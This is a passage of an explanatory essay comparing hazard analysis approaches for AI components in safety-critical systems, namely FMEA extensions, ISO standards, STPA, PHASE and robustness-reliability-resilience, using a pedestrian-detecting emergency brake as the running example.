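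ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, covers the same ground for all industries. It distinguishes three cases: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. It also sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I technology can meet existing safety standards. Class II technology cannot fully meet them, but engineers can identify the properties a component needs and find methods to achieve them. For Class III, no such set of methods is available. The case for extending existing standards assumes that components like the pedestrian detector belong in Class II.

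Both documents are provisional. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, little more than a year after publishing it. TR 5469 is a technical report, which is informative but not binding, and its successor will be a three-part specification, TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry by the German standards body, describes Part 1 as requirements for use with existing functional safety standards. Part 2 will give guidance. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. TR 5469, published in 2024, was still current in August.

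In 2019 the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE began joint work on a process standard, designated ARP6983 and ED-324, for aircraft systems that use machine learning. The committee limited the first version to components that finish learning before they enter service, which avoids the problem of a design that changes in flight.

### FMEA for data and training

A conventional FMEA can record little about a detector that misses a pedestrian, but many steps in producing the detector can go wrong. A process FMEA lists those steps instead of parts, and ISO/IEC includes it among the methods for components trained before use. For the pedestrian detector, a table might begin like this, again with invented scores from 1 to 10.

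| Step | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Too few night pictures of people in dark clothes | Detector misses such people after dark | 9 | 6 | 5 | 270 | Set a minimum number of pictures for each combination of light and clothing |
| Labelling | Labellers leave out people half hidden by parked cars | Detector learns to ignore them | 9 | 5 | 8 | 360 | Have a second group label a sample independently and compare |
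| Training | Retraining for electric scooters makes the detector worse at finding wheelchair users | Car does not brake for a wheelchair user | 9 | 4 | 4 | 144 | Repeat the tests for every group of road users before each release |
| Deployment | Engineers compress the network to fit the car's processor, which changes its answers | Miss rate in the car exceeds the rate in the test | 9 | 3 | 6 | 162 | Repeat the tests on the processor used in the car |

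The labelling row scores highest because the mistake is hard to notice. If the same people label the test pictures in the same way, the test will count the detector as correct when it misses a half-hidden pedestrian. A second group of labellers who can't see the first group's boxes would expose many omissions. If this lowers the detection score from 8 to 3, the product falls from 360 to 135. The team then has to correct the labels and retrain the detector, which should also lower the occurrence score.

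The occurrence score needs a new meaning for labelling mistakes. A camera freeze can be scored by how often it happens per hour of operation, but a labelling mistake is present in every car from the day of sale. The analyst has to estimate how often a car meets someone the detector has learned to ignore, using traffic data rather than a component's failure record. Teams that score how often labellers make mistakes will get a different ranking of failure modes.

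US Navy engineers have tried a related method, functional hazard analysis, on learned components. Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, analysed a hypothetical system in which two robots carry hazardous packages to one recipient, whom a neural network has to recognise in profile. A delivery to the wrong person counts as catastrophic. The engineers found that the method identified the dangerous functions as well as it does for conventional software. Functional hazard analysis starts from what a system does, and the harm from a wrong delivery doesn't depend on whether the software was trained or written.

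The analyst uses three new columns in the table to record whether a function relies on sampled or approximate data, whether ordinary code could do the job, and whether the function has to act without a human or a conventional check. A second table, for subsystems, contains questions about the training data. For instance, if a message between two subsystems can arrive corrupted, the team has to say whether the training data includes the effects of such corruption and whether they can find or make enough examples.

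For software with the most control over a catastrophic hazard, the US military's safety rules require a set of tasks that includes analyzing the code itself. Nagy and colleagues consider the full set probably impossible for a learned function, so they recommend giving such functions less autonomy. A team can use their tables to see where it needs strong evidence, but the tables do not supply that evidence. The robots in the exercise were fictional and the software was unfinished, so nobody could check whether the extra columns prevented any accidents.

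### Data and targets for each scenario

The National Academies describe a way to produce some of that evidence. The team first divides the operational domain into a catalogue of scenarios, such as a right turn across a crosswalk in the rain. For each scenario and each learned component, the team specifies how much training data it needs, how the data must vary and what error rate it will accept.

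To choose these numbers, engineers collect some data, train a trial version and plot its accuracy against the amount of data. They use this learning curve to estimate how many more pictures they need to reach a target accuracy. They set the target by weighing the cost of the data, the errors that remain and the cost of dealing with those errors elsewhere in the car.

Take the earlier detector, which misses 1 pedestrian in 9,000 by day and 9 in 1,000 by night. With one encounter per 1,000 hours, nine in ten of them in daylight, it causes 10⁻⁶ dangerous events per hour. The manufacturer wants 10⁻⁷ and allots half of that to the night. The targets are then

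day: 5×10⁻⁸ / (0.9 × 10⁻³) ≈ 1 miss in 18,000

night: 5×10⁻⁸ / (0.1 × 10⁻³) = 1 miss in 2,000.

The daytime error rate has to fall by half and the night-time rate by a factor of 18. On the simple assumption that the error rate varies inversely with the square root of the amount of data, the team needs 4 times as many daytime pictures and 324 times as many night-time ones. An infrared camera or a lower speed at night may well be cheaper than collecting that many pictures.

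Targets for each scenario still depend on the mix of scenarios. If half of the encounters happen at night, the same detector causes about 2.8×10⁻⁷ dangerous events per hour, nearly three times the limit. To stay within the limit for every possible mix, the detector could miss no more than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians in either scenario. Its night-time miss rate would have to fall by a factor of 90, which on the same assumption would require 8,100 times as many night-time pictures. The National Academies want public datasets on which researchers could train components to stay below a risk limit across a range of mixes. They found few public datasets for safety-critical uses of any kind.

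During training, engineers can penalise errors in dangerous scenarios more heavily. They also need data from outside the operational domain, such as fog and snow for a car restricted to good weather, to train a component that detects when the car has left that domain. If this component is too sensitive, the driving function will keep switching off in conditions where it would have worked.

A separate team then verifies the result. It writes its own data requirements and collects its own pictures, so that the test may include scenarios the developers forgot. The Academies also suggest having several teams write requirements independently, and regard good agreement between them as a sign that the requirements are valid. Agreement is weaker evidence when the teams have similar backgrounds, because engineers who went to the same universities and read the same accident reports may overlook the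 same scenarios.

### Steps for the system and steps for the component

McDermid and colleagues describe two processes that combine most of these ideas. SACE covers the whole autonomous system, and AMLAS covers each learned component in it.

In SACE, engineers define the conditions of use, identify hazardous scenarios and decide how the system should stay safe in them. They derive safety requirements from these decisions and pass some down to the components. They then use an FMEA to work upwards from the parts, with failure modes that now include misclassified or missed objects. They also address cases where the system leaves its intended conditions and no human can safely take over. They repeat the steps as the design changes and end by verifying the whole system.

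The York engineers also analyse perception and decisions separately. In one analysis they examine how errors could enter the system's model of its surroundings, and in the other they look for decisions that would be dangerous even if that model were perfect. Uber's software had both kinds of problem. It classified the woman as a vehicle, and later, after correctly placing her in the car's path, it delayed braking for a second.

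AMLAS starts from the component's role in the system and sets requirements for its performance and robustness. It then covers the data, the training, an independent test and the move to the vehicle's hardware. Engineers have applied it to a satellite component that detects wildfires, where a wrong location could endanger firefighters, and to software that advises doctors on treating sepsis. The safety case that Borg and colleagues wrote for the SMIRK emergency brake is more informative, because it shows that people who did not develop AMLAS can follow the process. But SMIRK ran in a simulator, so the case provides little evidence about whether the process makes real roads safer.

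### What a completed process can show

A team can carry out all these steps and still end up with a detector that misses too many people. ISO more or less concedes this. In its view, detailed requirements that would achieve an acceptably low risk are impossible to set because uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so fast. It instead gives principles for a safety argument that each project has to build for itself. McDermid and colleagues also admit that their approach "is not precise about the level of evidence needed". An assessor can check that the team has set a target for misses at night, but cannot look up what the target should be.

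They reply that published examples help engineers interpret the process, and that the work is unfinished. The examples do help with the form of an argument, but engineers can't use them to determine when the evidence is sufficient.

Experience with conventional software is a better argument for extending the standards. Conventional software standards also prescribe a process without proving that the product is safe, yet Bloomfield and Rushby know of no modern airliner accident caused by a failure of verification. This suggests that a careful process deserves some credit for AI-based systems too. How much is debatable, because aviation engineers verify their software against written requirements, while a pedestrian detector is specified mostly by examples.

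Simon Burton, a safety engineer who has worked on automated driving, concedes more about the limits of the established methods. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) argue that traditional techniques do not carry over to AI-based systems, because those techniques assume predictable behaviour, well-defined conditions, a complete specification and a responsible human to fall back on. They propose reducing uncertainty to an acceptable level, and suggest that engineers should be as certain as reasonably possible, by analogy with the older rule of keeping risk as low as is reasonable.

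Rueß and Burton also separate difficulties of the task from weaknesses of the technology. A child who runs out from behind a van is a problem for any detector, and the remedy is probably to drive more slowly past parked vans. A network that changes its answer when a few pixels change has a weakness in the technology itself, so engineers have to set a tolerance for it and design the rest of the car accordingly. The distinction helps engineers decide where to spend effort, but it leaves open who decides how much uncertainty is acceptable. Rueß and Burton call parts of their paper sketchy and speculative.

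The difference between extending the established methods and replacing them may be smaller than it appears. Burton and McDermid later co-wrote a report on automated driving, and the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Publications* describes its proposal as a new approach. The National Academies call for "a new engineering discipline" that draws on both machine learning and systems engineering. All of them keep hazard analysis, requirements and independent verification. The disagreement is over whether the additions can supply enough evidence for a component with no complete specification.

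ISO/PAS 8800 also tells manufacturers to collect data from cars in use and to re-evaluate the safety argument periodically. This is the most convincing answer to unforeseen hazards, since it doesn't depend on anyone predicting them. Its weakness is that, for the first cars sold, much of the evidence arrives after the public has started sharing the road with them.

### Whether AI teams use the methods

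A hazard analysis method can prevent harm only if engineers use it. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight people who work on complex engineered systems or teach AI engineering. All eight thought considering hazards was important, but only one described a formal, tracked process at their company, and even that process was hard to keep up to date with development.

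One of the main complaints was that hazard analysis could not keep pace with development. A participant who had tried to introduce a new method said that the company liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for the schedule. Another said that the work never ends, because the design has changed by the time the review is finished. Teams tracked hazards in spreadsheets that they had to update by hand. People analysing a learned component often did not understand how it worked and had trouble breaking it into parts.

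Other obstacles were organisational. One team left a designer out of its hazard discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title". Some organisations discouraged staff from looking for hazards at all, since a company that has documented a danger may find it harder to deny responsibility later. One employer, by contrast, paid a bonus to staff who had reported a potential failure that later occurred.

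Eight interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. The researchers approached 37 people through personal contacts and referrals, and those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in safety than their colleagues. The interviews also took place before ISO and ISO/IEC published their AI documents. But the methods above add steps for data, labels, retraining and field reports, and more required steps are unlikely to resolve complaints about time.

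Martelaro and colleagues want tools that fit into ordinary software development and informal exercises, such as card games, that bring designers and other staff into the discussion. McDermid and colleagues mention that machine learning might be used to generate FMEAs automatically. That would save time, but it might produce the well-filled forms that Stamatelatos and colleagues warned about, with less thought behind them.

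The interviews suggest that more teams would do formal hazard analysis if it were required. It was mostly confined to regulated industries, where companies have to show that they comply with a standard. Teams elsewhere often skipped it because they didn't have to do it.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) imposes such duties on developers of systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires them to design these systems for appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and for consistent performance in these respects throughout the systems' life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the developer measured it.

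To be robust, the systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that come from people or other systems. The article mentions backups and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve this. If a system keeps learning in use, developers must also reduce the risk that its own biased outputs distort what it learns next. The cybersecurity duties include measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause errors.

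These duties were due to apply from August 2026 to most high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Article 15 doesn't set error rates or specify a method of hazard analysis. It also doesn't apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own approval systems. The Act only requires the European Commission to take the Article's requirements into account when writing future rules for AI safety components in those vehicles. Article 15 will therefore affect a carmaker with a poor pedestrian detector only if the Commission turns "appropriate" into a requirement that inspectors can test.

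## The case for treating safety as a problem of control

The extensions to FMEA and the car standards give analysts more causes to look for, but analysts still mostly start from a part or a step that can go wrong. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks this is the wrong place to start. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), she argues that safety emerges from the way a system's parts interact, and that accidents happen when nothing keeps those interactions within safe limits.

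Leveson, like Bloomfield and Rushby, sees safety as an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to a whole system and not to any of its parts. She calls the limits a system must stay within to be safe "safety constraints". For example, a spacecraft's descent engines must stay on until it reaches the ground, and a ferry must not leave port with its doors open.

### Why Leveson separates safety from reliability

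Leveson's central claim is that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". Her main example of reliable parts in an unsafe system is the Mars Polar Lander. Unfolding the lander's legs during the descent produced spurious signals, as expected. The software treated these signals as a touchdown, as its requirements specified, and switched off the engines, so the lander crashed. The legs and the software had both met their specifications, but the designers had not considered how they would interact.

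A whole system can also be reliable and unsafe, like a chemical plant that never misses a delivery but leaks toxic gas. Conversely, a machine that shuts down safely at the slightest fault is unreliable but may never hurt anyone. Reliability and safety sometimes conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often but at a higher pressure, so a burst may do more damage.

These examples depend on defining reliability as meeting a specification. If the lander's specification had included a requirement to ignore signals from unfolding legs, engineers would have called the same behaviour a failure. But engineers use this definition when they measure failure rates, so a low failure rate is not evidence that the specification was right.

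Leveson goes further and calls FMEA inappropriate for safety analysis. She also considers fault trees inadequate if they focus on failed components. The lander example doesn't justify rejecting FMEA altogether, since analysts still have to find failures like the frozen camera. Fault trees can also include events such as a drawbridge opening at the wrong moment. Leveson believes that gradual improvements to the traditional methods have not made systems significantly safer, but that is hard to reconcile with commercial aviation's safety record.

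Leveson is more convincing when she warns against relying on duplicate parts and added safety devices. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) describe a near meltdown at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966. A piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. The three researchers prefer to remove the hazard or simplify the design.

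Dulac and colleagues also argue that engineers can protect people without predicting every cause of an accident. A shipbuilder can fit lifeboats without listing every way a ship can sink. Similarly, a car that drives more slowly at night gives its emergency brake more time to work, whatever makes the detector slow to find a pedestrian.

### What a controller needs

If accidents come from constraints that nothing enforced, engineers need to know what it takes to enforce one. Leveson's answer comes from control theory, the study of how a device or a person keeps a process within limits. A controller needs four things. For the emergency brake, they are:

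1. A goal: stop the car before it hits someone, and don't brake when the road is clear.
2. The ability to act: the software can command the brakes through the actuator.
3. The ability to observe: a sensor measures the car's speed, and the camera and detector show where people are.
4. A model of the process: the software keeps an estimate of where the car and the pedestrians are and where they are heading.

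Leveson traces many accidents to a process model that did not match reality. Thomas (2024) explains the loss of the Mars lander as one such mismatch, in which the software's model had the lander on the ground while it was still in the air.

People have process models too. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge believing the bow doors were shut. He could not see them from the wheelhouse, and no indicator light showed their position. The crew member who should have closed them was asleep in his cabin, and the officer who normally checked had gone back to the wheelhouse early to keep to schedule. The ship capsized, and 193 people died. The captain had a goal and could have stopped the ship, but he had no way to observe the doors.

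In the Tempe crash, by contrast, Uber's sensors did detect the woman, but the software's process model was wrong about where she was heading.

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), applies the same idea to whole organisations. Managers control engineers through budgets and deadlines, and regulators control companies through rules and inspections. Managers and regulators both need accurate feedback, as the braking software does.

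### STPA on the emergency brake

STPA is the hazard analysis method built on this model. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps, which analysts repeat as the design develops.

The analysts start with the losses that the people affected want to avoid. For the emergency brake, these include death or injury and damage to vehicles. Then they list the hazards, which have to be states of the whole system that its designers can do something about. Two are enough here:

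- H-1: The car does not keep a safe distance from a pedestrian in its path.
- H-2: The car slows so abruptly that the traffic behind cannot keep a safe distance.

"Brake failure" would not qualify as a hazard, because it is only one possible cause of H-1. Naming it this early would distract analysts from causes in which the brakes work. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint, such as "the car must keep a safe distance from pedestrians in its path".

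In step 2, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. A simple version for the emergency brake has four controllers.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's managers | Set release rules, deadlines and budgets for the retraining team | Test reports, accident reports, complaints |
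| Retraining team | Releases new versions of the detector to the cars | Test results, recordings from cars in use |
| Driver | Steers, accelerates and brakes; switches the emergency brake on or off | View of the road, warnings on the dashboard |
| Braking software | Applies and releases the brakes | Speed sensor, pedestrians marked by the detector |

Leveson and Thomas say that just drawing the structure can expose a flaw. Here, the driver and the software both control the brakes, so the team has to decide what happens if the driver presses the accelerator while the software is braking.

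A less obvious problem is that the retraining team will hear more about unnecessary braking than about missed pedestrians. A car can record false alarms, because the driver often overrides them, but it has no record of a pedestrian the detector missed. The team may therefore make the detector less sensitive. One remedy is to save the pictures whenever the driver brakes hard and the detector has marked nobody.

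Step 3 is to find unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular situation. There are four kinds: a controller doesn't give a needed command, gives a harmful one, gives a command at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues a command for too long or stops it too soon. The table applies these to one command from the software and one from the retraining team.

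| Control action | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software applies the brakes | A pedestrian is in the car's path and the driver is not braking (H-1) | The road ahead is clear and another car is close behind (H-2) | A pedestrian is in the path, but the command comes too late to stop the car (H-1) | The software releases the brakes while the car is still moving towards the pedestrian (H-1) |
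| Retraining team releases an update | The cars keep missing a group of pedestrians although a corrected version is ready (H-1) | The new version misses more pedestrians than the old one (H-1) | The team releases the update before repeating the validation (H-1) | Does not apply, because a release has no duration |

Each entry has to describe the real situation, not what the controller believes. "The software does not brake because it thinks the road is clear" mixes an unsafe action with one of its causes. Leveson and Thomas say that these four kinds of unsafe action are provably complete, but this claim doesn't cover the situations in which the actions occur. Analysts still have to think of those themselves, and they can also overlook some here, such as the pedestrian in the inflatable costume.

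In step 4, the analysts work out why each unsafe action might happen. Suppose the software doesn't brake for a pedestrian in the car's path. Its processor may have stopped, which analysts would also find with an FMEA. Its rules may be wrong, as with Uber's one-second delay. Or its process model may be wrong because the detector did not mark the pedestrian. The analysts then look for why the detector failed, such as a low sun or labellers who left out half-hidden people. They also look for cases where the software gives the right command but the car doesn't carry it out, perhaps because the road is icy.

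Correct feedback can also mislead a controller. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft with automatic brakes. During a skid, the anti-skid function may briefly bring the measured wheel speed to zero. The brake controller could then register the aircraft as stopped and fail to brake, even though it is still rolling down the runway.

### An update released without validation

The retraining team's row leads to a cause that an FMEA of the car's parts would miss. Suppose the team retrains the detector to recognise a new kind of electric scooter. Repeating the full validation would take three weeks, and the managers have promised the update by the end of the month. Because the engineers added only pictures of scooters, they believe the old test results still hold for other road users. Company rules require a new validation for a "new detector", but somebody has entered the release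 as a "data update". The cars install the update without a new validation, and it misses more wheelchair users than the old version did.

Every part of the car works as built. The mistake is the team's false belief about its own product, which nothing in the release process corrected.

The process FMEA described earlier does have a row for retraining that makes the detector worse at finding wheelchair users. But its safeguard is to repeat the tests before each release, which the team fails to do here. A careful analyst could add a row for skipped tests. STPA makes the analyst more likely to identify this problem, because the method requires considering who can release an update, what those people believe when they release it and how they would find out that they were wrong.

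The analysis leads to requirements for the company as well as the car. For example, each car could block any update that lacks a signed validation record for that exact version. Managers could also receive a list of the road-user groups included in each test, so they can see before the release if a group is missing.

### Comparisons with FMEA

Leveson and Thomas claim that tools built on STAMP can find everything the older methods do, and more. There is little direct evidence for this from systems like the emergency brake. In *Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, Sulaman and colleagues applied STPA to a collision avoidance system and, with moderate effort, identified 14 inadequate control commands or events in the first step. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues later compared the results of an STPA and an FMEA of the same forward collision avoidance system and found that the two methods "deliver similar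 analysis results".

This counts against the strongest claims for STPA, but it is one comparison on one system. The researchers did the STPA first, so its results may have influenced what they looked for in the FMEA. If they drew the system's boundary around the car, they also had no reason to examine the people who release its software, where STPA should have the greatest advantage.

*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* examines STPA and functional hazard analysis, the method that US Navy engineers tried on learned functions. It concludes that STPA is the better choice for software-intensive systems that interact with one another. The result is plausible because Leveson designed STPA for interactions between systems, and it doesn't contradict the finding on FMEA.

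### Dobbe's seven lessons for AI

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, argues that people who build and regulate AI have yet to absorb what safety engineers learned from earlier software. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, takes seven lessons from Leveson's book and applies each to AI:

1. Reliable components are not enough, so look for hazards in the whole system. Engineers can adjust a crime-prediction model to remove bias, but if police still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, those arrests become biased training data for the next version.
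2. A chain of events doesn't explain an accident well. Ask which constraints were missing. After a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot in 2016, one possible constraint was to allow the vision system only where its errors could not create a hazard.
3. Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk. A model trained to reduce its average error combines many dangerous situations into one number, so engineers should state those situations and their safeguards separately.
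4. Operators make errors because of the conditions they work in. In the Tempe crash, the NTSB blamed the operator but also Uber's weak oversight and its failure to deal with complacency.
5. Reliable software can still be unsafe, because most serious software accidents come from wrong requirements and not from coding errors. Dobbe thinks the problem is especially bad for large language models, which are so flexible that developers struggle to impose reasonable safety requirements on them.
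6. Systems drift towards higher risk, especially under pressure to cut costs. Operators need audits, incident investigations and reporting systems to notice the drift.
7. Blame gets in the way of safety. People report problems only if they don't expect punishment for it.

Dobbe also uses the four conditions for control to examine a scandal in the Netherlands, where the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. A risk classification system had influenced whom they suspected. In Dobbe's analysis, the system informed decisions about families (action) using illegitimate inputs (observation). It did not represent what a false accusation would do to a household (model) and had no safeguards against false accusations (goal). Many families went into debt, and some lost their homes. He argues that if the designers had included these effects in the process model,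 they could have set constraints such as a proper way to appeal.

The analysis is persuasive as an explanation, but Dobbe made it after the harm was known. A ministry could have carried out an STPA beforehand and listed fraud as the only loss. The handbook allows managers, regulators or customers to choose the losses, and families claiming benefits may not be consulted. Dobbe recognises this and wants vulnerable people to have a say in the design.

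He also warns that it would be naive to expect these strategies to transfer easily, because AI's flexibility makes it hard to write an accurate process model. He thinks the strategies are valuable partly because they can show when people should not use AI at all. The lessons rest mainly on accidents and on experience in fields such as aviation, so they support the claim that AI projects neglect system safety more strongly than the claim that STPA would fix those projects.

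### How PHASE adapts STPA

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tested how well STPA works on AI by trying it on three real cases. They then wrote a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). Rismani, the lead author, carried out the analyses, and the other two reviewed them. She gathered information differently for each case:

| Case | Type of AI | People consulted |
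|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies, Netherlands | Linear regression | A preliminary meeting with the developer and data scientist, plus a published paper |
| Insulin doses from an artificial pancreas, Canada | Reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its actions | Two researchers, in monthly meetings over eight months |
| Storyboards for videos | Text-to-image models | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants |

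Rismani and colleagues drew three system boundaries for each case, covering activities such as data collection, model development and use, and made a control diagram for each of the nine boundaries. They found that the four steps of STPA still worked but needed some changes.

In step 1, they widened the list of losses beyond death and injury to include loss of privacy, comfort and creativity. In step 2, they allowed the same component to be a controller in one setting and not in another. The sepsis warning is only advice if doctors can ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the software in effect controls the doctors. Step 3 needed the fewest changes, though whether an action was unsafe often depended more on the social setting than on its exact timing.

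The most useful findings came from step 4. People who trained a model often used data that another group had collected earlier, with no feedback between the two. Doctors might misunderstand an alarm and order the wrong test, even if the model had passed an accuracy check when tested on its own. For the text-to-image models, a safety filter might be badly designed because the analyst responsible had too little time to review the data before launch.

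Rismani and colleagues also describe a class of loss scenario that they consider unique to AI, in which retraining, updates or wider use change what a system can do faster than its safeguards change. The unvalidated update to the emergency brake is an example. They say traditional STPA doesn't typically cover such changes. This seems overstated, since the handbook tells analysts to consider rules that become inadequate over time because of changes, and Leveson devotes a lesson to drift. PHASE makes AI teams look for these changes in the right places, but the changes aren't a new kind of cause.

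Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that three cases cannot represent all of AI. They chose the cases partly because they could work closely with the developers, and companies that hide their methods would be harder to analyse. They checked the hazards against published research and with experts, and tried the guideline with students in a graduate course. But they didn't give the same cases to a second team using FMEA, or follow the systems to see whether the analysis prevented harm. The study shows that STPA can describe quite different AI systems, but not how much safer it makes them.

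### Effort, judgement and missing probabilities

STPA takes time and expertise, and the AI engineers interviewed by Martelaro and colleagues already found both scarce. Rismani and colleagues list this as a limit of PHASE, and they provide templates and a worked example to reduce the effort. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting before the design is finished, when the analysis can be as simple as one controller, one control action and one controlled process. Starting early also makes changes cheaper, but engineers still have to repeat the analysis after each retraining.

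The results also depend on who does the analysis. Analysts choose the boundary, the losses and the situations in which a command is unsafe, and they can leave the managers out of the diagram. Rismani and colleagues suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds work separately and then compare their lists. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a formal structure for loss scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. FMEA, the older method, also depends on judgement, so this is more a reason to check an STPA carefully than a reason to prefer FMEA.

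A more serious objection is that STPA does not produce probabilities. Leveson and Thomas call it a worst-case method and tell analysts not to argue about how likely a scenario is. Teams can still rank their findings by the severity of the loss. But ISO 26262 requires carmakers to rate hazards, and some engineers have combined STPA with FMEA partly to meet that requirement.

Leveson replies that design errors are not random events. The lander's software would have switched off the engines every time it received the same signals, so engineers would have learned little from a failure rate. This argument works well for conventional software and less well for a pedestrian detector. No detector can always satisfy the constraint "the software must brake whenever a pedestrian is in the car's path". A detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 violates it, and so does one that misses 1 in 100,000,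 although the second is a hundred times better. To choose between them, the manufacturer needs error rates for each scenario, as the National Academies recommend.

Dobbe would answer that engineers should expect the model to make errors and concentrate on making those errors harmless. For instance, the car can slow down at night, but how much it should slow down depends on how often and at what distance the detector finds people in the dark. STPA can identify the constraint, but the team still has to measure the detector's performance to find out whether the car meets it.

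A learned controller's process model may also be unreadable. In the emergency brake, an engineer can see that the detector marked nobody, though not why. If a single network turned camera pictures directly into braking commands, engineers might not be able to identify any point at which it represented the road as clear. Analysts could still list its unsafe commands, but they would have trouble explaining them in step 4.

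Rismani and colleagues faced this problem with the text-to-image models, whose developers had little insight into what the models had learned. They therefore drew the boundaries of their analysis around the people who build and use the models, who could still choose the data, set a filter or decide not to publish a picture. That is sensible for a storyboard, which a person can inspect before anyone else sees it. A driver cannot inspect a braking command before the car acts on it, so the analysis of the emergency brake would have to lead to limits on the network's commands or on the conditions in which the car may use it.

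## The case for robustness, reliability and resilience together

Even if engineers cannot explain why a network gives a particular command, they can design the car around it so that a wrong command does less damage. Reginald Holmes and Hanumanthrao Kannan, of the University of Alabama in Huntsville, generalize this idea in *A Systems Engineering Perspective on Safety of AI-based Systems*. They argue that engineers should make AI-based systems robust, reliable and resilient, a combination they call R3.

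Holmes and Kannan presented it on 28 September 2023, the second day of a workshop in Washington. The Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a university-based centre that works for the US Department of Defense, summarises the talk in a few lines in its *AI4SE 2023 Report* (2025). Fretter's *The three R's of dependability* had already used the same three properties to describe how far people can depend on a computer service. Holmes and Kannan applied them to AI and to safety.

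### What each property covers

Holmes and Kannan take their definitions from earlier engineering literature:

- Robustness is the extent to which a system continues to function despite faults in its subsystems or parts.
- Reliability is the probability that a system performs satisfactorily for a given period under specified operating conditions.
- Resilience is the ability to withstand a major disruption with acceptable degradation and to recover in a satisfactory time.

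An emergency brake can have any one of these properties without the other two. The table compares three badly designed brakes.

| | One camera breaks | A year of ordinary driving | Snow covers the windscreen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust only | A second camera takes over | The detector misses many pedestrians | The brake stays off until somebody takes the car to a garage |
| Reliable only | The only camera is gone, so the brake stays off until a garage visit | The detector misses very few pedestrians | The brake stays off until a garage visit |
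| Resilient only | The brake stops, warns the driver and resumes at a lower speed limit, using radar | The detector misses many pedestrians | The brake warns the driver, heats the glass and resumes within two minutes |

Robustness, reliability and resilience overlap in practice. With the failure rates used earlier, the hardware of a brake with one camera has about a 0.998 probability of lasting 10,000 hours without a failure. Adding a second camera makes the brake more robust and also more reliable, raising that probability to about 0.999. Resilience overlaps with robustness because a system has to withstand a disruption before it can recover from it. However, a resilient system may work less well for a while, whereas a robust one keeps working.

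Holmes and Kannan also use "robustness" in a second sense. Their definition covers faults inside the system, but they later describe a robust AI system as one that copes with situations it was not explicitly trained for, such as heavy rain or a sudden road closure. A second camera keeps the brake working if one lens breaks, but it doesn't help with a pedestrian in an inflatable costume, because both cameras send images of the same costume to the same detector. A team that claims its system is robust therefore has to specify which faults or situations it can handle.

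### The argument from unpredictable behaviour

Systems engineers traditionally predict what a design will do and then control it, but Holmes and Kannan point out that this gets harder as systems become more complex. AI adds to the difficulty because many models reach decisions in ways people can't follow, and because models may keep changing after release. Connected systems can also pass failures on to one another.

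The result is emergent behaviour, which arises from interactions between parts and which nobody designed into any one of them. It can be useful or dangerous. The talk's main example is the fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot in 2016, and it is dedicated to Joshua Brown, who died in the crash. It lists several undesired behaviours that contributed or may have contributed, including limited sensors, a failure to brake, a complacent driver and unclear limits on what the system could do.

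If engineers cannot predict every such behaviour, they cannot write a safeguard for each one, but they can give the system properties that help whatever the cause. The system should perform consistently in ordinary conditions, keep working when something disturbs it, and return to a safe state when it cannot keep working. For example, if a self-driving car's sensor fails in a busy junction, the car should switch to another sensor or stop safely.

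This resembles the earlier point that a shipbuilder can fit lifeboats without listing every way a ship can sink, and it is a good reason to want all three properties. It is less clear that they deal with unpredictability itself, because reliability is a probability under specified conditions and gives no assurance about others.

Resilience has a different limitation, because recovery can start only after the disruption is detected. If a camera goes dark, the software can detect the failure at once and start the fallback. But if the detector misses a person in a strange costume and reports high confidence, nothing triggers the fallback. Even if the software finds the mistake a minute later, recovery won't help the person the car has hit. The argument therefore works best for disruptions that the system can recognise while there is still time to act.

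Holmes and Kannan list FMEA and fault tree analysis among the methods for a future assessment framework that would combine robustness, reliability and resilience (R3). A team would still try to predict hazards, and would use R3 partly to protect against the ones it missed.

### The objectives for a self-driving car

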